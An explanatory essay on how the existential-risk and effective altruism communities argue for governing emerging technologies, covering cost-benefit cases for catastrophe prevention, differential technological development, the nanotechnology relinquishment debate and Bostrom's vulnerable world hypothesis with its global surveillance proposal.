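# How the existential risk and effective altruism communities approach the governance of emerging technologies

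## The two communities and their case for government action

Existential risk research studies events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. The two communities overlap, and since the 2010s people from both have tried to get governments to act on technologies that might cause a global catastrophe, above all biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). They began with reports and briefings, and by 2026 they were also backing bills, arguing for treaties and spending money on elections. Their opponents include libertarians and technologists who expect regulation to do more harm than the technologies would, and critics who think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does.

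### Where the communities came from

The existential risk community has its roots in transhumanism, a movement that welcomes the prospect of technology turning humans into something "posthuman". The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent years discussing this and many other subjects on mailing lists with the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for AI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The libertarian investor Peter Thiel was at one time its lead donor. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, the institute's staff originally set out to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. They turned to the dangers of AGI in 2005, after concluding that such a system might kill everyone.

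Bostrom got his own institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), in the same year. James Martin, a rich technology writer, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, and according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, a small portion of the gift paid for FHI. Sandberg (2024), an insider, warns that his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is neither unbiased nor complete. In the early years three salaried researchers and a director worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because academic funders would pay for it. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. FHI grew to about 40 staff. In 2020 the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and the institute closed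 on 16 April 2024.

Other institutes had formed by then. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director. In the United States, the MIT professor Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk gave the new institute $10 million in 2015.

Effective altruism started from a different problem, which was how to choose charities to support. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, and the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill did much of the founding work. In an early paper, Ord showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by orders of magnitude, so a donor who chooses carelessly can lose 99% of the good the money might have done. Ord also worked at FHI, and Sandberg describes a steady exchange in which effective altruists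 took up existential risk and FHI's researchers began to pick topics by asking where their work would make the greatest difference.

*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's premature extinction, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. The second half of the definition covers a world in which people survive but can never recover what they lost. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism as, roughly, the ethical view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral tasks facing people today.

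People hold these commitments in different combinations. An effective altruist may give all their donations to malaria prevention and care little about the distant future, while a researcher of existential risk may have no interest in comparing charities. Anyone can want to prevent extinction simply because they don't want to be killed.

Even those who agree that AI is the main danger disagree about how hard it will be to control and how suddenly it will advance. According to Campos and Schiff, the early thinkers at MIRI and FHI thought it extremely hard to make AGI reliably pursue human values, and expected progress to accelerate sharply at some point. The effective altruists who gained influence from 2015 were less pessimistic on both counts, and many of them worked at or with AI companies. The pace of progress matters for policy because governments can learn from each generation of systems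 and adjust their rules only if progress is gradual. Stopping early therefore looks much more attractive to people who expect a sudden jump.

### The public-good argument

The chapter by Beckstead and Ord appeared in *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It*, the 2014 annual report of the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser. They begin by conceding that the benefits of technology have far outweighed the harms, and that ordinary technological risk is therefore no reason for alarm. Over 150 years, average income in the UK rose more than sevenfold in real terms and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to about 80, and they give technology much of the credit. Those figures already include the harm from every industrial accident and unforeseen side effect along the way.

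Their worry is about a handful of exceptions, which they find among the things people make rather than in nature. To show this they first put a ceiling on natural risk. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Suppose that nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out in each century. The chance of lasting this long would then be

(1 − 1/500)^2,000 ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8%. It would have taken remarkable luck to get here, so the true natural risk is probably lower than 1 in 500. They repeat the exercise with *Homo erectus*, a close relative that survived for about 1.8 million years, and a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. Here their arithmetic slips. The chapter gives both results as less than 2%, but (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 comes to about 2.7%. The slip does little damage, since a risk of 1 in 4,600 would bring the figure under 2%.

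A more serious difficulty is that only a species that has survived can make this calculation, so it will always find that it has not yet died out, whatever the odds were. FHI's researchers spent years on this problem, and Sandberg reports that a 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall drew on that work to estimate an upper bound on natural extinction risk. He thinks the paper makes a strong case that human-made risk is higher than natural risk.

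Beckstead and Ord have only suggestive evidence about the size of human-made risks, which the low upper limit on natural risk does not measure. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", though a nuclear war would not necessarily cause human extinction. Natural selection limits how deadly pathogens become, because one that kills all its hosts dies with them, but genetic engineers might remove that limit. In 2001, Australian researchers modifying mousepox, normally a mild disease in mice, accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even in mice immune to the original virus. Their other example besides AI is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which a single country or even a wealthy individual could in principle undertake.

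Beckstead and Ord are careful in their claims about AI. A 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited researchers in the field drew 29 replies. The respondents gave a 50% chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2050, and an 8% chance of an outcome as bad as existential catastrophe. Beckstead and Ord advise against taking these numbers at face value, because AI researchers are experts in building systems, not in forecasting social consequences, and most of those invited did not answer. They also report that a panel of about 20 leading AI researchers met in 2009 and came away sceptical of the radical scenarios, although they fault the panel for giving no arguments. They conclude only that nobody can rule the risk out, and that governments should therefore look into it.

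The case for government action is that lowering the risk of a global catastrophe is a global public good, meaning it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Markets undersupply such goods because sellers can't charge the people who benefit. Single states undersupply them too. For example, a safety measure might cost a country with 1% of the world's population £100 million and spare the world £1 billion of expected harm. The country's own share of the benefit would be about £10 million, so a government acting purely for its own citizens would decline. For some threats, even cooperation among most countries isn't enough, since one that refuses to comply could endanger all the rest.

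The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief with authors from FHI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Cambridge centre, adds that new dangers are harder to address when protection is a public good. In an ordinary market, a few speculators who take an unheard-of danger seriously can move prices by betting on it. With a public good, all the parties have to agree on what avoiding the danger is worth before anyone pays. Both documents also argue that safety rules put concentrated costs on an industry and its regulators, while the benefits are spread across many people and are invisible when the rules work, so the lobbying tends to come from one side. Many of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot vote.

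These last two obstacles are failures of government, so the case for state action also predicts that states, left to themselves, will do too little. This helps explain why the communities went on to put people and money into policy work instead of publishing the argument and waiting. Libertarians can accept the same diagnosis of political failure and conclude that it counts against state action.

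The brief also estimates the expected cost of a catastrophe. World output in 2014 was about $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3%, all future output was worth more than $2,000 trillion in that year's money. If a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of that, or $200 trillion, and has a 10% chance of happening over a century, or roughly 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $200 billion a year. The 10% probability is the least reliable assumption. It came from participants in a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, who were likely to be more worried than most people. With a probability of 1%, the expected loss falls to $20 billion a year.

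Given sums of that size, the requests were mild. Beckstead and Ord wanted governments to include extreme risks in horizon-scanning and policy research, but did not name a particular law. The Future of Humanity Institute brief proposed an official review modelled on the Stern Review of climate economics, an anonymous line for scientists to report safety concerns, and compulsory insurance for institutes doing dangerous research. Bostrom's ideas about changing the order in which inventions arrive (differential technological development) went further than these requests.

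### A case without longtermism

Longtermists have an extra reason to care about extinction, because it would prevent all later generations from existing. The brief quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate of some 500 trillion people yet to come. A number that large outweighs every other factor in a calculation.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that this is a defect for a government. Many voters do not accept that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future people never existed. If they did accept it, the argument would justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies that reduced the risk by a tiny amount. No democratic government could sustain such a policy. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism and write for a volume on it, but they want governments to use the ordinary cost-benefit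 analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

That method rests on the value of a statistical life, which officials estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, or the extra wages they demand for small increases. If people will on average pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, then 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to avert one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, but Shulman and Thornley use $7 million, the bottom of the department's range.

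Their programme covers biosecurity, nuclear risk and AI safety, and they expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

1. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9.
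2. A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The money goes out at the start and the benefit arrives at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

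The programme therefore passes a cost-benefit test, with $646 billion in benefits and $400 billion in costs. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the spending is justified even if future generations are given no weight. The calculation also excludes benefits to people outside the United States. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley think more realistic (a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

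The obvious objection is that the probabilities are guesses, since no event of this kind has ever happened and there is no frequency to measure. Shulman and Thornley take their starting level of risk from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. They concede that the AI estimates are the most speculative, and that AI researchers' answers to an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in the wording. The 0.1-point reduction in risk from the programme has even less support. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand.

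They reply that the estimates need not be accurate, only above some low value. This is partly right. The programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so the assumed effect could shrink by more than a third and the benefits would still cover the costs. But the level of risk matters more than the reply suggests. If the chance of catastrophe is 1.85% a decade, a cut of 0.1 points removes about one-twentieth of it, which seems a modest goal for $400 billion. If the chance is really 0.1%, the programme has to remove three-fifths of the danger to break even. Someone who thinks Ord's estimate is too high by a factor of two or three can therefore accept the argument, but someone who thinks it is too high by a factor of twenty has no reason to.

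Shulman and Thornley give a better answer for pandemics in a footnote. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. A pandemic that bad happens about once a century, so reducing the 1% annual risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than their pandemic measures cost. This argument doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. The $16 trillion estimate is also probably too low, since it was based on 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed toll has passed 1.2 million. There is no equivalent argument for AI, where the case still depends on theory and expert opinion.

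More than nine-tenths of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise is for biosecurity, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, though AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures. Nearly everything on the list is spending. The total leaves out the losses from laws that delay useful products, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of consumer goods and cures for disease. Their result therefore supports paying for research and monitoring, but it can't settle whether a government should license AI models or halt their development.

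They end by promising to press governments for no more than cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future, and they want other longtermists to promise the same. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, which they think could fund extensive refuges where survivors could wait out a disaster. Their stated reason for the promise is that people may fear that longtermists with loosely accountable power would use the state to impose burdens on people alive today, and this fear alone could marginalize longtermists.

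### Choosing causes, and the turn to policy

Effective altruists compare causes by asking how large a problem is (importance), how few resources others already devote to it (neglectedness), and how much progress extra effort would bring (tractability). The three fit together as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

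The factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million raises the resources of a $10 million field by 10%, but those of a $10 billion field by only 0.01%. The money therefore does more good in the smaller field, unless the larger one is far more important or tractable.

Existential risk scores very high on importance by definition. It also looked neglected, since Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020. Its tractability was always in doubt. FHI's 2016 mission statement, which Sandberg reproduces, follows the same test closely but adapts the tractability condition to research. The institute would take up questions that were critically important, unduly neglected, and open to "at least some useful new insight".

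At first the test favoured research, since hardly anyone had studied these risks and a few good papers could start a field. As the research matured, the test began to favour policy. FHI's staff came to see that even a complete technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because companies and governments would still have to adopt it. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined the institute to set up a programme on AI governance. It became the institute's largest team, and in 2021 it left the university to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Governments also have money and powers that others lack. A programme like Shulman and Thornley's would cost thousands of times what Ord thought the world spent each year on existential risk from AI, and only governments could fund it or bind a company that didn't want to cooperate.

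It is much harder to establish whether policy work is tractable than whether a malaria net works. Campos and Schiff point out that environmentalists can measure water quality or carbon dioxide, while people trying to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe can't tell from its absence whether they helped. They have to rely on indirect signs, and how they interpret each sign depends on a prior view about where AI is heading. A method that began with measured health outcomes therefore relies, in this field, on strategic bets about which careful people disagree.

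After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, politicians who had ignored AI wanted briefings, and the few people who could give them were suddenly in demand. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, rapidly expanded its grants for AI policy. Meanwhile, technology companies were investing more than any charity could match, and they came to employ the best-paid researchers and control the most advanced models.

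## Nick Bostrom's proposals: changing the order of inventions, and global surveillance

The 2014 documents called for very little from governments, but Nick Bostrom had already made a more ambitious proposal in 2002, when he argued that people should try to change the order in which dangerous and protective technologies arrive. In 2019 he asked whether civilisation could survive its own inventions without watching everyone on Earth and giving some global authority the power to overrule states. Both ideas go back to a dispute about nanotechnology around 2000.

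### The nanotechnology debate

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that would build things with atomic precision. Some might be "replicators", bacteria-sized robots that make copies of themselves out of dirt or living matter. The technology could make goods cheap and plentiful, but a replicator that escaped, or that a terrorist designed as a weapon, could consume the biosphere.

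Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* (2000) that humanity should give up research of this kind, as well as similar research in genetics and robotics. Twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction came largely from government laboratories, and a nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium, which someone has to mine and refine. The new technologies were commercial, and their danger came from knowledge that anyone could copy.

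Joy did not think people could defend themselves against such technologies. Drexler had suggested a shield of nanomachines that would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy answered that the shield might attack the biosphere, as in autoimmune disease, and that shields against any of the three technologies would come too late. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", or limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, on the reasoning that they would take enormous effort to create but others could then copy them easily. Treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed.

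He admitted that enforcement would be hard. Inspectors would have to check ordinary companies on an unprecedented scale, and people would resist the loss of privacy. Scientists would also need an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues.

The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama later joined the call for a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). Technologists were mostly hostile. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil replied that these developments were inevitable and should be met with ethical guidelines and oversight. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) called relinquishment unrealistic.

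The guidelines already existed in draft. They came from a workshop in Monterey in February 1999, to which the Foresight Institute, a California non-profit founded in response to Drexler's book, had brought a dozen people, including Drexler. Their central rule was that no replicator should be able to copy itself in the natural environment. Designers could ensure this by making the device depend on an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. They could also encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would turn it into nonsense, which would stop the machine from evolving. The group modeled the guidelines on the US National Institutes of Health's rules for recombinant DNA, which private laboratories followed voluntarily.

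Joy attended a session on the draft in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The Foresight Institute released the first public version that June. Ralph Merkle, one of the participants, argued in the institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) that democracies had to continue the research, partly to pre-empt secret work by undemocratic regimes.

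The participants did not endorse a treaty. They argued that a 100% effective ban might avoid the risks, but that a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. This is a good argument against relying on a ban, but it is a stronger argument against relying on a voluntary code, since anyone willing to break a treaty will also ignore a guideline. In a later version of the document, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) concedes that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get around most guidelines. He also weakens Joy's favourite precedent, the biological weapons treaty, by pointing out that states violated it on a massive scale from the beginning.

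The institute had hoped that organisations funding nanotechnology research would adopt the guidelines. Jacobstein reports that it was difficult to get them accepted because of their open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation. By 2006 the guidelines had become a set of scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5.

### Bostrom's answer in 2002

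Bostrom belonged to the same circle. He gave a talk on human extinction at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. He then posted the written version on the institute's website, under the title *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and wondered whether it might become a Foresight white paper. It appeared in a journal the next year as *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). *Existential Risks* lists ways humanity might come to a sudden end, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology is first, ahead of nuclear war, and a badly programmed superintelligence is fourth.

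Bostrom held that the usual ways of handling a dangerous technology would not work for existential risks. People normally learn by trial and error, and they have adjusted their habits and institutions after many epidemics and industrial accidents. They cannot do this after a disaster that leaves no survivors.

Bans fail for a different reason. Some technologies have great commercial value and need neither rare materials nor large factories, so in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, somebody will develop them anyway. A law against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer prevents most of the damage even if a few factories cheat, but with a replicator that can spread by itself, a single breach could wipe out humanity.

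Bostrom also rejected a general ban on technology because he considered the development of a "posthuman" civilisation part of humanity's potential. Humanity could never develop one if technology stopped for good, so he listed permanent stagnation as an existential disaster.

Bostrom thought that if dangerous replicators were about to spread and a country refused to join a system of controls, a powerful state or coalition should first try persuasion and then, as a last resort, attack. He thought the attacker might afterwards owe compensation to that country's people, since most of them would have had little to do with their leaders' decision.

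### Differential technological development

For everything short of that emergency, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He used nanotechnology as an example.

1. A destructive replicator looks much easier to build than a worldwide defence against replicators.
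2. If research simply takes its course, the weapon therefore arrives first, and there is a period in which anyone who has it can use it and nobody can stop them.
3. A ban can't be relied on to cover this period, because a single violation is enough.
4. The length of the period is not fixed, however. Delaying the weapon shortens it from one end, and bringing the defence forward shortens it from the other.

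A simple example, which is not Bostrom's, shows how much a shorter gap can reduce the risk. Suppose each month of the dangerous period carries a 1% chance that someone releases a replicator. Over 24 months, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%. If the defence arrives a year sooner, the chance falls by nearly half, to about 11%, even though nobody has prevented any invention.

In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted more work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and he wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as much as possible. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helped attackers and defenders equally.

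Bostrom's most surprising recommendation was to get superintelligence early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help to design defences against nanotechnology. Having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also thought there was a strong initial case for pursuing surveillance technology as vigorously as possible, because it would make regulations easier to enforce.

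Jonas Sandbrink, Allan Dafoe, Anders Sandberg and two colleagues revised the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), focusing more on how one technology changes the risk from another than on whether a technology is good or bad in itself. They described three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A safety technology makes the risky one less dangerous, as screening customers' orders does for DNA synthesis. A defensive technology limits the damage once something has gone wrong, as a vaccine does. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power can when it replaces coal. Substitutes are a useful addition because a government that can offer one doesn't need to ask companies to give up a profitable product for nothing in return.

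### Can anyone choose the order?

Differential technological development works only if people can tell in advance which technologies will protect them, and Bostrom's early advice shows how difficult this is. In a 2002 paper, he ranked nanotechnology as a greater danger than superintelligence, which he treated partly as a cure. More than twenty years later, nobody has built a self-replicating assembler, and AI is the main worry of the two communities. A funder who had followed the paper would have sped up the technology that many of Bostrom's readers now want to slow down. In the same paper, Bostrom describes surveillance both as a protective technology and as the means by which a bad world government might make itself permanent.

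Even the intention behind a piece of research is a poor guide to what it will produce. The Australian scientists who made mousepox so lethal had been trying to design a contraceptive for pest control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had described the general difficulty in 1980. A technology is easy to steer while it is young, but nobody knows then what it will do, and by the time its effects are clear, too many people depend on it for it to be changed easily.

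In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom accepts that this is a difficult strategic task but replies that some cases are easy. Cheaper ways to enrich uranium help people who want bombs, and slightly cheaper nuclear power doesn't make up for that. Better monitoring of disease outbreaks helps almost nobody do harm. I think this reply succeeds for technologies with a narrow purpose but helps little with general-purpose ones such as AI, where the choice matters most.

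Others object that trying to influence technological development is pointless because people will eventually invent everything anyway. Bostrom accepts a version of this premise, but not the conclusion. His "technological completion conjecture" states that, unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

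But the conjecture doesn't cover when technologies will arrive. Even if every dangerous technology and every defence is certain to be invented, it matters a great deal whether the defence comes first or twenty years late. Delaying an invention can also mean that it arrives in a calmer political period. Bostrom uses the same point about timing to answer scientists who say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. He argues that a scientist whose work makes no difference to when a discovery happens is wasting time and money and should stop for that reason, while one whose work does make a difference is responsible for the change in timing.

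Bostrom acknowledges that changing the order of inventions has a limit. For some dangers, an adequate defence may be far harder to build than the weapon, or may be impossible. Reordering will not help in those cases, because there is no defence to develop first. Bostrom's 2019 paper is about such cases.

### The urn of inventions

The paper, which was partly funded by the European Research Council, compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls do moderate harm or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, and Bostrom attributes this more to luck than to careful policy.

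Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's version, a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery would have been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If a government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments would have tried to confiscate the world's glass and batteries.

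The arithmetic of the urn is simple if each draw is independent and carries the same risk. These numbers are only an illustration, since Bostrom gives none. With a 0.1% chance of a black ball on each draw, the chance of finding at least one in 1,000 draws is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. After 5,000 draws it is more than 99%. A danger that looks negligible for any single invention becomes almost certain if people keep inventing for long enough.

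Both assumptions are questionable, however. If humanity has already made 10,000 important draws, a 0.1% risk per draw would have left only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding a black ball. The risk must therefore have been much lower for most of history, though it may be rising as inventions become more powerful.

The draws are also not independent. Technology can reduce dangers as well as create them, and a vaccine platform or a better detector can make many later discoveries safer. Suppose that the first invention has a 0.1% chance of being a black ball, and that each invention makes the next one 1% less likely to be one. Then the total chance of ever drawing a black ball is only about 9.5%, even if the draws never stop. The result depends almost entirely on whether protection accumulates faster than danger, which the metaphor doesn't show. Bostrom admits that the urn is too simple,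 and suggests imagining strings that tie some balls together and textures that give a clue to a ball's colour before anyone pulls it out. His formal claim requires only one capability that arrives before anything can contain it, so it doesn't depend on the draws being independent.

### The hypothesis and its conditions

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than 50% in world output lasting more than a decade, which is a much lower bar than extinction. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be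 at all confident that it is false.

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's description of the present world, and it has three features.

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
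3. People's motives are diverse. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

How these features cause a disaster depends on the technology. In the simplest case, the world of easy nuclear weapons, destruction becomes simple enough for the apocalyptic residual to carry out. The easier attacks are, the less harm each one has to do to bring about a disaster. If an unskilled person could make a hydrogen bomb at home, hundreds of separate attackers would together wreck civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would last only a few years.

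In another case the danger comes from governments acting for ordinary reasons. During the Cold War each superpower kept submarines that could retaliate after an attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whoever struck first would have survived more or less unharmed, and fear alone might have started a war. He thinks a race to build superintelligence could have a similar structure, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a less careful rival.

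A third possibility requires no powerful actor. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, billions of people making small, sensible decisions about driving and heating could together ruin civilisation.

Finally, a technology might have a hidden flaw that even well-meaning and well-coordinated people would miss before using it. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the 1954 calculation rather than the 1945 one.

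### Four remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Humanity could restrict technology, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

Bostrom dismisses a general halt to technology for the reason he gave in 2002. He still supports differential technological development as a partial measure that gains time.

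Changing motives doesn't help much either, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future weapon. Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly across orders of magnitude, so that a weapon that lets one person kill a million people is roughly as likely as one that lets a person kill a hundred million. Halving the number of would-be attackers makes a difference only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. A halving covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it removes about 10% of the risk if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude and 5% if it spans six, which matches the figures Bostrom gives. Changing the attitudes of a few powerful governments would be more useful, since two rivals that became as friendly as Finland and Sweden would have little reason to fear a first strike.

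That leaves policing, which can stop individual terrorists, and global governance, which can restrain governments that want to launch a first strike. Neither can replace the other, and a pathogen that one person could make would require both, because any country that failed to monitor its own population would endanger everyone else. In Bostrom's view, a state that refused to do this monitoring on grounds of personal freedom, even one with a constitutional right to privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

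Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. The threat of punishment can't stop people who don't mind dying, so the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing.

Bostrom describes one possible system of global surveillance, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the pictures and sound in real time. If it detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a "freedom officer" in a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people watch the officers for abuse. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors.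 Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of everything such a system could be used for.

Bostrom writes that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, the whole world could be continuously monitored for less than 1% of world output. He assumes this price and doesn't derive it from the cost of the equipment or the officers. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the bill would have been about $1.1 trillion, or about 1.2% of that year's world output of roughly $87 trillion at market exchange rates. The share falls below 1% only if one adjusts output for the lower cost of living in poor countries. The difference hardly matters to the argument, and Bostrom expects savings on crime to more than cover the cost.

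Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build a worldwide monitoring system after a black ball appeared. Building one would take many years, but a blogger might need only a week after a laboratory published a result to explain how to misuse it. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to activate it.

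### The case against the surveillance remedy

The most direct objection to global surveillance is that it may itself cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom made the point himself in 2002, when he included on his list of existential risks a world government that uses advanced surveillance to protect itself from revolt and so permanently limits human progress. Tyrannies have always been vulnerable to conspiracy, rebellion and foreign enemies, but a global state that saw and heard everything would be much less vulnerable to them.

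This objection is stronger because the definition of devastation sets a low bar. Civilisation could recover from an event that killed 15% of humanity but not, by definition, from a permanent tyranny. Suppose that an unmonitored world has a 20% chance of devastation over a century, and that one devastation in twenty leads to permanent collapse. The existential risk is then 1%. A surveillance system that prevented every devastation, but had a 2% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny, would double that risk. It would also save 240 million lives in expectation, if each devastation killed 15% of 8 billion people. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could therefore have more reason than a longtermist to accept the system. These numbers are invented, but any defence of the tag needs an estimate of the chance of tyranny, and Bostrom doesn't offer one.

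Bostrom offers two replies. A surveillance system could require permission from several independent bodies before anyone looked at the data, and could show viewers only what they needed. A careful project begun in calm times might also prevent a brutal one that a government would otherwise build hastily after a disaster. The second reply is plausible if some such system is coming anyway, but if not, the careful project would create the danger it was meant to contain.

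Liberty may also help keep people safe. Scientists find flaws in dangerous plans because they can publish and criticise, and open societies can try different policies and copy the ones that work. Bostrom concedes that people who are always on the record may become bland and conventional, and that a single world government would have no rival to show that there was a better way. He also mentions the journalist Howard Morland, whose article on the secrets of the hydrogen bomb appeared in *The Progressive* in the late 1970s over the objections of the US Department of Energy. Morland believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from public scrutiny. An agency that justified its powers by a danger it couldn't describe would be very hard to hold to account. The programmer Vitalik Buterin has a similar concern, and his idea of defensive acceleration relies on decentralised technologies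 for protection.

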